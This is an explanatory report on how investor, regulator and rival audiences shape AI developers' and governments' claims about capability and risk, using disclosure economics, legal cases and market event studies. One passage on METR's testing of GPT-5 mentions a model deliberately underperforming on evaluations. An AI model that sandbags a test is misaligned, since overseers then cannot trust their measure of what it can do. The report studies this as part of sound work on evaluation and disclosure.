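# How Market Confidence and National Prestige Shape Public Claims About AI Capability and Risk

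## What developers and governments say about AI, and to whom

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems regularly tell the public what those systems can do and how dangerous they might be, and governments make both kinds of statement too. A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do, how cheaply its developer built it or how fast it is improving. A risk claim is a statement about the harm a system could cause or how well its developer controls that harm.

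People act on what developers and governments say about AI. Investors put money in or pull it out, customers sign contracts, regulators write rules, and rival companies and countries decide how fast to move. Developers and governments therefore have a stake in how people react, which can lead them to make claims that depart from the evidence. But many speakers with something to gain tell the truth, so an incentive to distort a claim does not prove that anyone distorted it.

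### One finding, several audiences

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that such abilities are "dangerous in the wrong hands" and "invaluable" for repairing software, and that it did not plan a general release. It gave the model to eleven partners, among them Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

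Regulators took the news as a threat to the banking system. On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday. For the banks, the news concerned the software they use to run their own business. *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) cites a source who said officials wanted to be sure the banks were taking steps to defend their systems. JPMorgan belonged to two audiences, since it was a launch partner with access to the model and the Treasury had also invited its chief executive.

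Investors saw a strong product. Eight days after the announcement, some had offered Anthropic new money at a valuation of about $800 billion, more than double February's $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). When Fortune (2026) reported a $965 billion valuation in late May, it listed the Mythos preview alongside a surge in consumer use and annualised revenue that had grown from $10 billion to over $47 billion in about five months. The timing of the offers doesn't show that the warning raised the price, because growth that fast would have drawn investors anyway.

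Even a single audience, such as investors, can react to the same news in opposite ways. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) followed 13 listed cybersecurity companies whose shares sold off in April but were up 64.4% for the year by early November. Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as 'Mythos moment' fails to cheer investors* (2026) reported that demand for security software rose after the Mythos announcement, yet CrowdStrike's shares dropped 7% in a day in June because its forecasts fell short of investors' hopes.

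### Four ways to bend a claim

Shading means making a claim stronger or weaker than the speaker's own evidence supports, through wording, omission or timing. A shaded claim can still be literally true. Speakers can overstate or understate either capability or risk, so there are four kinds of shading.

The most familiar kind of misleading claim overstates what a model can do. When Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025, it published scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. A reader would have assumed that one product earned all the scores. Overstatement wins the developer customers and standing, and perhaps makes investors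 more receptive. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) makes the same point about AI tools for public debate, singling out vendors among the enthusiasts who promote them.

The clearest example of understated risk comes from driverless cars. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian and then dragged her roughly 20 feet. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) recounts that Cruise left out the dragging in public and suggested that the car had stopped on impact, while reporting rules required it to give regulators the full account. A company in that position stands to keep its permit, passengers and share price. Officials who want to keep the public calm can have a similar motive.

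A developer that overstates risk can make its product look more powerful than it is, and companies that sell protection gain from the alarm. Anthropic's warning about Mythos invites this suspicion because Anthropic also owned the product. However, the evidence on the software flaws supports the company. Anthropic described several that the software's maintainers had already repaired, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Writing on launch day, the software developer Simon Willison thought the restricted release was justified (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Anthropic's further claim that the fallout for economies and national security "could be severe" is a forecast that this evidence does not test.

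### Why a developer might understate a capability

The fourth distortion is understating capability. A company normally wants buyers to think well of its product, but it may understate what the product can do because high capability can trigger costs.

Claiming that a model is highly capable can trigger safety obligations that the developer has set for itself. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company will not release a model that it rates "high" in a risk area until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). A lower rating would let it release the model sooner and with less work. In February 2026, OpenAI nevertheless treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" in cybersecurity, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" the model reached that threshold. This was not shading, because OpenAI disclosed the weakness of the evidence alongside the rating in *GPT-5.3-Codex*,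 the model's system card (the account of tests and safeguards that accompanies a release).

The rating still drew OpenAI into a dispute that a lower rating would have avoided. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that the company had skipped other safeguards that its framework attaches to a "high" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI rejects that reading but concedes that the wording is "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

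Governments can also disrupt a developer's business. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for wider use. Three days later, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic announced that the US government had intervened on national security grounds, and it suspended access. A competitor that saw this happen has a reason to describe its own next model more modestly. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, leaves some room for this because it requires large developers to define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capability.

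Rivals are another audience for what developers say. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that companies use to speed up their own research. It warns that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards such work, competitors might feel compelled to follow. Saying nothing, or describing the shift modestly, can delay their response. The paper counts this pressure among the legitimate reasons for keeping some details private, so a developer can have the same motive for understatement as for justified secrecy.

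### Where the claims appear and who checks them

The cost of a false statement depends heavily on where the speaker makes it.

| Channel | Main audience | Who checks it | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Customers, press | Nobody beforehand; users and rivals afterwards | Reputation; action under consumer-protection law |
| Benchmark scores | Customers, researchers | Usually only the developer | Mostly reputation |
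| System card | Researchers, regulators | Outside testers, where the developer invites them | In California, up to $1 million per violation for false claims about catastrophic risk |
| Risk report (a periodic assessment covering all of a developer's models) | Regulators, safety researchers | Outside reviewers at some companies | The same California penalty |
| Earnings call | Shareholders | Analysts, by asking questions | Investor lawsuits; action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
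| Prospectus (the filing before a first public sale of shares, such as Anthropic's) | New shareholders | Lawyers, auditors and SEC staff, before the sale | Buyers can sue the company without proving intent |
| Official statement | Public, markets, other governments | Journalists and legislators | Political standing |

Benchmark scores get the least checking relative to their influence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than 5%. These gaps are not necessarily signs of slanted reporting, because testers use different settings and the 5% threshold ignores chance variation. But developers rarely publish the details a reader would need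 to find the cause. Where both a developer and an outsider had scored the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers filled in none.

Company reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, look little better. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 of these reports and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation, while 22 took at least some of competing models' scores from other reports.

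California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban covers both launch posts and system cards, and its wording applies to exaggerating danger as well as hiding it. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. No similar ban covers ordinary capability claims, which fall under general fraud and consumer law.

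California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An analysis for the California Assembly reports that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported in May 2026, it takes in $1 million about every eleven minutes, so for a company of that size the fine matters less than the publicity and lawsuits that might follow.

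Securities law is a stronger check, but it works best against precise statements. Investors sued General Motors and Cruise over statements about their self-driving technology and an accident. The court let claims proceed over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but rejected those over "fully driverless", which it thought investors would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Pao and colleagues, who are partners at a law firm, advise their readers that plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements. This advice is sound for the client, but it encourages companies to make claims that nobody can test.

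Government officials face almost no legal risk for their official statements. Three days after the bank meeting, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In its launch post, Anthropic mentioned talks with US officials but described the restriction as its own decision, to last until it had better safeguards. Both accounts may be true, but each credits the speaker's own side with the caution, and neither audience had a document to check the account against.

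### Telling shading from error and secrecy

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false. Shading often involves no lie. For example, a developer may run ten tests and publish accurate results for only the six its model won. In an honest error, the claim matches the speaker's evidence, but the evidence is wrong. A test can understate a model's ability because the testers failed to draw it out fully or because the model held back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for deliberate underperformance when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning suggested that this was unlikely.

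Justified secrecy is hard to distinguish from omission because the two look the same from outside. It helps to ask whether the speaker would have withheld the material whatever it showed, and whether seeing it would change a reader's conclusion. Withholding details of an unrepaired software flaw is easy to justify, since publishing them would help attackers. For many of the Mythos flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. Once a flaw is repaired, the company can release the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since.

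A missing benchmark score is much harder to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published result on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test. The public record does not show whether their developers never ran the test or ran it and did not publish the result.

Private records are the most direct evidence of shading, because they show what the speaker knew at the time. In the Cruise case, the court compared the company's public account with what it had to tell regulators. It held that the gap was enough for investors to allege that the statements were false and that the company knew this or was reckless. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and did not find fraud. SB 53 will produce more such records. Large developers must send the state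 regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and any developer that redacts a document it must publish has to describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. A mismatch can still be innocent, since a summary for a regulator may cover one family of models while a chief executive's remark may cover the whole company.

A single later correction is weaker evidence of bias than a series, because anyone can be wrong once. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, so a speaker whose corrections nearly all remove something flattering probably slanted the original claims. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If the company later raised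 that estimate for the same months, the revision alone could not show whether it had deliberately understated the August figure or made a mistake. That would depend on what information Anthropic's staff had when they wrote the report.

An outside reviewer with access to the withheld material can sometimes answer the second question about secrecy directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, unless otherwise noted, the redacted information was not important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less to gain from the answer than the companies do.

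Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company's "negative findings were softened or withheld". They propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the first. They judge that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

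## Why markets do not force full disclosure

Outside audits would matter less if investors and customers could get the truth out of a developer by assuming the worst when it stays silent. In 1981 two economists proved that this works under certain conditions, because every seller with something better than the worst to report then has a reason to speak up. AI developers seldom meet all of those conditions, and it matters which one fails, because a rule that fixes one failure can leave another untouched.

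### How silence becomes bad news

The proof concerns the disclosure of verifiable information, which a speaker can hide but cannot fake, because the audience can check it once it is shown. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may write an exact number on the box, write "at least six" or write nothing, but gains nothing by lying, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards.

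Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six items". If the box held seven, the seller could have written "at least seven items" and charged more, so a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

The argument also works when there are many sellers. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing. Once they do, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45, and the students above 2.45 reveal theirs too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only a student with the lowest possible average has nothing to gain by revealing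 it.

Suppose buyers pay some price s to a silent seller. Only sellers whose products are worth less than s will stay silent. The average value of their products is then also less than s, so buyers are overpaying and will lower the price. The same thing happens at every price above the value of the worst possible product.

Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. If his assumptions held for AI, a disclosure law would add nothing, because developers would publish every result voluntarily and readers would treat a missing benchmark score as the lowest possible.

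Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a seller with many pieces of data, but pointed out that the buyer must be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reader of a system card cannot do that, which is why the two Indian models' missing science scores are so hard to interpret.

### When the developer may have no result

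In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price if released but wouldn't harm the business. One explanation is that investors are unsure whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell managers who are withholding bad news from those who have no news. Jung and Kwon developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

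To see how much hiding this allows, let the quality of AI models lie anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. With probability p a developer has no test result, and it cannot prove that it has none. A developer that does have a result publishes it if it is above some cutoff t. The silent developers then form two groups:

- A share p of all developers has no result. Their average quality is 1/2.
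- A share (1 − p)t has a result below the cutoff. Their average quality is t/2.

Investors cannot tell the groups apart, so they value every silent developer at the combined average. A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, since otherwise the cutoff would move. The value of silence therefore equals t:

[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)t] = t

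Multiplying out and collecting terms gives p(1 − t)² = t². Taking the square root of both sides gives √p(1 − t) = t, and so:

t = √p / (1 + √p)

If p is 0.25, then t is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 1/3, so developers with a result hide it if it falls in the bottom third. Substituting t into the expression for the two groups shows that √p of all developers are silent, which is one half here. Half of these silent developers have no result, and the other half are hiding one.

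| Chance of having no result (p) | Cutoff for publishing (t) | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

Even a small chance that a developer has no test result lets others hide bad ones. When only one developer in a hundred lacks a result, the rest can still hide theirs if it falls in the bottom 9%. The investors are not gullible. Smith notes that they give silence the lowest value that any pattern of hiding could justify. Their suspicion also affects developers with nothing to hide. When a quarter of developers lack a result, those that never ran the test have an average quality of 1/2, but investors value them at 1/3.

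Smith thinks this model suits drug companies, because investors do not know when a trial will produce results. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a manager surely knows something about the company's earnings. AI has cases of both kinds. A large developer can hardly claim it never ran a popular coding benchmark, but it could plausibly have skipped a new and expensive test of whether its model helps people build weapons.

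If developers announced tests in advance, they could not later excuse their silence by saying they had no results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for outside reviews, a contract that would let the developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that a result existed, and blocking the report would look bad. A developer could still say that the findings contained trade secrets, and that excuse would need a separate remedy.

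Readers' limited attention also lets sellers withhold results. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N results, and showed that the seller can present the k best. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable true results and withholding unfavourable ones. A buyer who knows N can allow for this by assuming that every missing result is no better than the worst one shown. But a reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can be badly misled. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean of the best five out of 20 will be about 0.86 on average, compared with 0.5 for a developer that ran only five tests and published them all.

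### When showing a result is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a fixed cost of disclosure, c, also stops the unravelling, even if everyone knows that the manager has a result. In Smith's account, a developer at the cutoff T gets T − c if it publishes and the average value of everyone below T if it stays silent. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so the two payoffs are equal when T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore leads developers to hide the bottom fifth of results, and at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody publishes.

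Disclosure can require paying for an audit, but in AI the larger deterrent is probably that a result can help rivals. Smith's slides distinguish good news that discourages competitors from good news that encourages them. A developer that has cut its computing costs through a private deal with a chip supplier can safely announce this, because rivals cannot copy the deal and may retreat. But if it has found a better training method, it has a reason to keep quiet, because rivals would learn from the announcement that the method works.

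Critics of Verrecchia's model ask why the cost of disclosure should be the same for every result. Smith cites a 1990 paper by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party can take an action that harms the company, and is more likely to do so after good news. In some outcomes of that model, companies reveal only middling results and hide both the worst and the best. The other party could be a new competitor or, in AI, a government, as in the US intervention over Anthropic's new models in June 2026. If developers expect more such interventions, they may withhold their most impressive results as well as their embarrassing ones.

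A rule requiring developers to announce their tests would do little about this kind of silence, because the audience already knows the result exists. Showing the result confidentially to a regulator or outside reviewer would make disclosure less damaging, provided the reviewer keeps the result secret and the public trusts the reviewer's summary.

### When nobody can check the claim

Much of what developers say is too vague to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot test this claim because "best" has no agreed meaning. Such a claim is cheap talk, a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check.

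Cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker and the audience want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Wolitzky (2024) works through a numerical example in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course. Suppose a model's quality again lies between 0 and 1, investors want to value it correctly, and the developer wants a valuation 0.1 above the truth. If investors believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each one, so investors cannot believe them.

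Investors can, however, believe a statement that only says whether quality is above or below 0.3. Investors who hear "below" value the model at 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" value it at 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like a valuation of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Developers with weaker models prefer the lower valuation because the higher one is much too high for them, and developers with stronger models prefer the higher one, so every developer tells the truth.

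A third range would not fit, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. If the bias reached 0.25, even two ranges would not fit, and the developer's statements would convey no information. The upper range is more than twice as wide as the lower one, so an admission of weakness is more informative than a claim of strength.

The example assumes that the developer doesn't want to be overrated by too much. A developer raising money may want the highest valuation possible, in which case investors learn nothing from its praise of its model. Comparisons are an exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it can credibly say which product is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a customer can put some trust in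 a developer's statement that its model is better at coding than at legal work. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a slight preference for selling one product could lead the seller to recommend it regardless of quality.

Grossman proposed warranties for qualities that buyers cannot check. For example, a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't need to prove any skill in advance. But Grossman's proof assumes that the buyer cannot affect how often the product fails. This assumption fits AI poorly because the harm often depends on what users do with the model, and a developer would be rash to promise compensation for all of it.

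### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Investors tend to reward capability, while regulators may respond to it with restrictions. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied cheap talk before two audiences and found that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest. Wolitzky's summary of the case where it increases honesty fits AI well. The speaker wants to exaggerate to one audience and understate to the other, and these temptations cancel out when the speaker addresses both in public.

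Suppose that a model is either powerful or ordinary, and compare what the developer gains and loses if people believe that it is powerful.

| | The model is powerful | The model is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from investors | 5 | 2 |
| Cost from regulators | 3 | 3 |
| Net effect of claiming power in public | +2 | −1 |

A developer with a powerful model and a developer with an ordinary one would both claim to have a powerful model if they spoke only to investors, so investors would ignore them. If they spoke only to regulators, both would claim to have an ordinary one. A public claim reaches both audiences. The developer with the ordinary model gains less from claiming power because customers soon find out that the claim is false. Only the developer with the powerful model benefits from claiming power in public, so both audiences can believe what they hear.

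This honesty depends on how strongly regulators react. If their response reduced the developer's payoff by less than 2, the ordinary developer would also claim to have a powerful model, and if it reduced the payoff by more than 5, the powerful developer would understate its model's capability. The developer can also avoid this trade-off by telling everybody that its model is both powerful and well controlled, since investors respond to the first claim and regulators to the second. This is harder where capability alone triggers obligations, as a "high" rating does under OpenAI's own framework.

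When a developer can prove its claims, how much it discloses may depend on whether it speaks in public or in private. *Lobbying with two audiences* compares public and private statements that the audience can verify, and finds that a speaker might reveal everything to each audience in private but not to both in public. Public silence puts less pressure on developers to disclose because investors fear a weak model while regulators fear a dangerous one. If people assume that a silent developer's model is weak, a developer with a dangerous model can avoid regulators' scrutiny by saying nothing. If they assume it is dangerous, a developer with a weak model can keep its investors by saying nothing. This is an argument for confidential reports to regulators, such as those California now requires, even though the public learns less from them.

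### Inflated results that fool nobody

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a scale. Many real claims fall in between, because the speaker can distort them but doing so has drawbacks. For example, a developer can tune a model to a particular benchmark, but this takes engineers away from better work and risks embarrassment later.

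The economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that managers may sacrifice larger future earnings to raise current earnings, even when investors fully expect it. In a simpler version based on a benchmark score, suppose each extra point a developer reports raises its market value by k, and inflating the score by b points costs cb²/2, so each further point of inflation costs more than the last. The developer's net gain, kb − cb²/2, is largest at b = k/c, where the next point would cost exactly what it earns.

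Suppose k is $4 million and c is $2 million. The developer then spends $4 million to inflate its score by two points. Investors can make the same calculation and subtract two points from every published score. They value the company correctly, so the developer deceives no one despite the expense.

The developer would still be worse off if it reported its true score. Investors would subtract two points anyway and value it $8 million too low, while it would save only $4 million by not inflating. Developers would all be better off if they could bind themselves not to inflate, but none of them gains by being the first to stop.

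In the same example, if the penalty c doubles, perhaps because outsiders start to repeat the tests, inflation falls to one point and the wasted money to $2 million.

In the model, investors end up with the right value only if they know k and c. In practice, some developers can inflate their claims more easily than others. Investors who discount every developer's claims by the same average amount will then overrate those that find inflating easy and underrate the scrupulous ones. After LeCun's remarks about Llama 4, a reader knew to discount Meta's scores but could not tell by how much.

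### Evidence that managers delay bad news

The best evidence on whether managers behave as the theory predicts comes from ordinary listed companies. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for signs of delay in share prices. They reasoned that if managers let good news leak out early but withhold bad news until they no longer can, prices should move more on the day of a bad announcement than a good one.

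Suppose a piece of good news and a piece of bad news each justify a 5% change in a company's share price. If investors learn most of the good news in the weeks before the announcement, the price may rise only 2% when the news is announced. The bad news comes as a surprise, and the price falls by the full 5%. *The Effect of News*, a review of the study, lists the bad news examined as dividend cuts and revisions to managers' forecasts. Kothari and colleagues found the larger reaction to bad news that they had predicted and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

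Their method cannot measure the delay itself. Boards are usually reluctant to cut a dividend, so a cut may be bigger news than a rise. The share price would then fall more after a cut than it climbs after a rise, even if managers had announced the cut at once. *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) identifies the underlying difficulty that researchers don't know what bad news managers hold privately, and notes that earlier studies had reached conflicting answers.

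As a substitute, they used short selling, in which traders bet that a share will fall. They treated the amount of short selling that other factors did not explain as a sign of private bad news. When this amount was high, managers disclosed less bad news in their forecasts and regulatory filings, which supports the idea that managers withhold it. But the measure is indirect. Short sellers can be wrong, and some may pick a company because its managers seem secretive.

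There is also evidence that managers are more open than the simple models predict. Smith cites a 2020 paper by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the standard models could not explain how often managers forecast bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they wait. Together, the studies make it likely that managers delay bad news on average, but they don't justify assuming that any particular silent manager is hiding something.

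### What to expect from AI developers

If the hiding models are right, AI developers should withhold more results where they have a believable excuse, such as when a test is new or expensive or when the result would help a rival. Counting the gaps in published tables cannot test this, because a gap could be a hidden result or a test that nobody ran. Someone would need to compare the developer's internal list of tests with what it published.

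Real audiences are probably less clever than the ones in economic models of disclosure. Milgrom's buyer responds to every omission with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". A journalist writing about an AI model on launch day sees a table of good scores and may not think about the missing ones. A developer with such readers can hide far more than the economic models predict.

In the models, the audience also has a fixed idea of what a complete report would contain. AI developers write much of that standard themselves and can change it. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and *Silent Revision* (2026) compares the edits to these documents with each developer's own account of what it changed. If a developer drops a commitment to run a test and doesn't mention the edit, later readers won't notice that a result is missing.

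The basic models assume that a manager cares only about today's price, but a developer returns to the same investors, customers and regulators every few months and can lose their trust. That risk should make developers more candid than the models predict, although less so just before a large sale of shares. The models also assume that disclosure does not change the facts being disclosed, so they cannot describe a warning that causes the harm it predicts, as in a bank run.

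Developers choose which tests to run, but the simple versions of the argument assume that their knowledge arrives by chance. This is the most important problem for anyone writing disclosure rules. A law that made developers publish every result would stop them from hiding bad ones, but it would also give them a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Requiring the tests as well as the results would prevent this, as long as the regulator knows which tests to require.

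## How share prices reward and punish claims about AI

The theory of disclosure assumes that a speaker gains from a high valuation. Executives of listed companies gain personally, because they usually receive part of their pay in shares. An executive with a million shares worth $100 each gains $5 million when the price rises 5%. A company about to sell new shares also benefits, because at the higher price it can raise the same sum with almost 5% fewer shares, which leaves its existing owners with more of the business.

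Share prices and claims about AI can reinforce each other. If an executive announces that a model has a new ability and the share price rises because investors expect higher profits, the executive may learn that such announcements are rewarded. That lesson may lead the executive to claim more in the next announcement than the evidence supports. Economists can measure how prices react to news well, but they can rarely observe what an executive learns from the reaction.

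### Isolating the effect of one piece of news

An event study estimates the effect of news on a share's price by comparing the share's return around the news with the return expected without it. Suppose a company's shares have typically moved 2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of an announcement, the shares should rise 2%. If they rise 5%, the researcher attributes the extra 3 percentage points, called the abnormal return, to the announcement. Averaging over many announcements reduces the influence of unrelated news, which should push prices up about as often as down.

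The method measures only how investors react to news they did not expect. An impressive and accurate claim may not move a developer's share price if investors already expected it, and a good model can lower the price if they had hoped for a better one. News may also leak before the announcement. A researcher can start measuring earlier to include the reaction to the leak, but a longer window also includes reactions to more unrelated news.

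Unrelated news sometimes hides how investors react to claims about AI. Axios' *AI keeps powering and pressuring the Nasdaq* reports that Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, in the same week that President Trump announced global tariffs, which rattled all stocks. Nobody can tell from that week's prices how investors reacted to Llama 4's benchmark scores, which LeCun later described as fudged.

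A release gives investors a product and claims about it at the same time. Even a perfect event study of releases would not show whether investors were responding to what the model could do or to what the developer said it could do.

### Share prices around 65 model releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), the largest event study of model releases, examines which companies other than the developers gain when AI advances. It leaves out the developers' own shares because several of the leading developers had none on the market. The study builds a weekly index of growth in AI use from the records of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. For each listed US company, it measures how closely the shares followed this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

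They then compared the most and least exposed fifths of companies around each release. Their list has 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they call frontier providers, and 36 from other developers. The table gives the average gap in returns between the most and least exposed companies. The adjusted figures account for market movements and company traits such as size, profitability and recent price gains.

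| Trading days measured | Frontier releases, unadjusted | Frontier releases, adjusted | Other releases, unadjusted | Other releases, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.13% | 0.61% | 0.46% | 0.28% |
| Release day and next day | 0.70% | 0.45% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Release day to five days later | 1.73% | 0.93% | 0.98% | 0.25% |

Highly exposed companies did 1.73% better around frontier releases, but the adjustment reduces that gap to 0.93%. The adjusted gap is significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large up to one time in ten. For other developers' releases, none of the adjusted gaps is distinguishable from zero.

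The gap began to open before frontier releases and levelled off about five days after them. If launch claims had fooled investors, the gap should have closed once customers tried the models. It did not close within ten trading days, but customers may need much longer to find out whether a model saves them money.

Among S&P 500 companies, AppLovin, which makes advertising software, is the most exposed to AI model releases, and the vaccine maker Moderna is the least. Surprisingly, the chip designer AMD is also near the bottom. The study therefore shows that releases shift value between companies across the economy, but not that a developer can raise its own share price by praising its model.

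### What falling bond yields can reveal

Researchers can use bonds to study what investors expect of the whole economy. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the annual returns a buyer can expect, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size adds about 1% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years.

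To check whether chance could explain the falls, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, results this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect, after correcting for testing many bonds. Over 30 days on either side the figure was 13%, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker. Much of the movement came in the two or three weeks before the release, which may reflect leaks, as some outsiders have access to models before the public does. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early.

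The fall in yields is puzzling because belief in an AI boom and belief in an AI disaster should both push them up. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. People who expect a catastrophe to kill them also have little reason to save.

In a simple economic model, a fall means that investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have had to lower expected annual growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. They concede that these numbers may seem surprisingly large, and they consider other explanations:

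- **Inequality.** AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Yields could then fall even if investors expect the economy to grow faster.
- **Saving by the rich.** If the gains go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of what they get, demand for safe bonds rises.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds less risky. However, the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around releases, which counts against this explanation.

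No bond would be worth anything after human extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction alone should move the prices of all bonds with the same maturity by the same percentage. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones. Changing beliefs about extinction, or about a world of unlimited abundance, therefore cannot fully explain the price movements.

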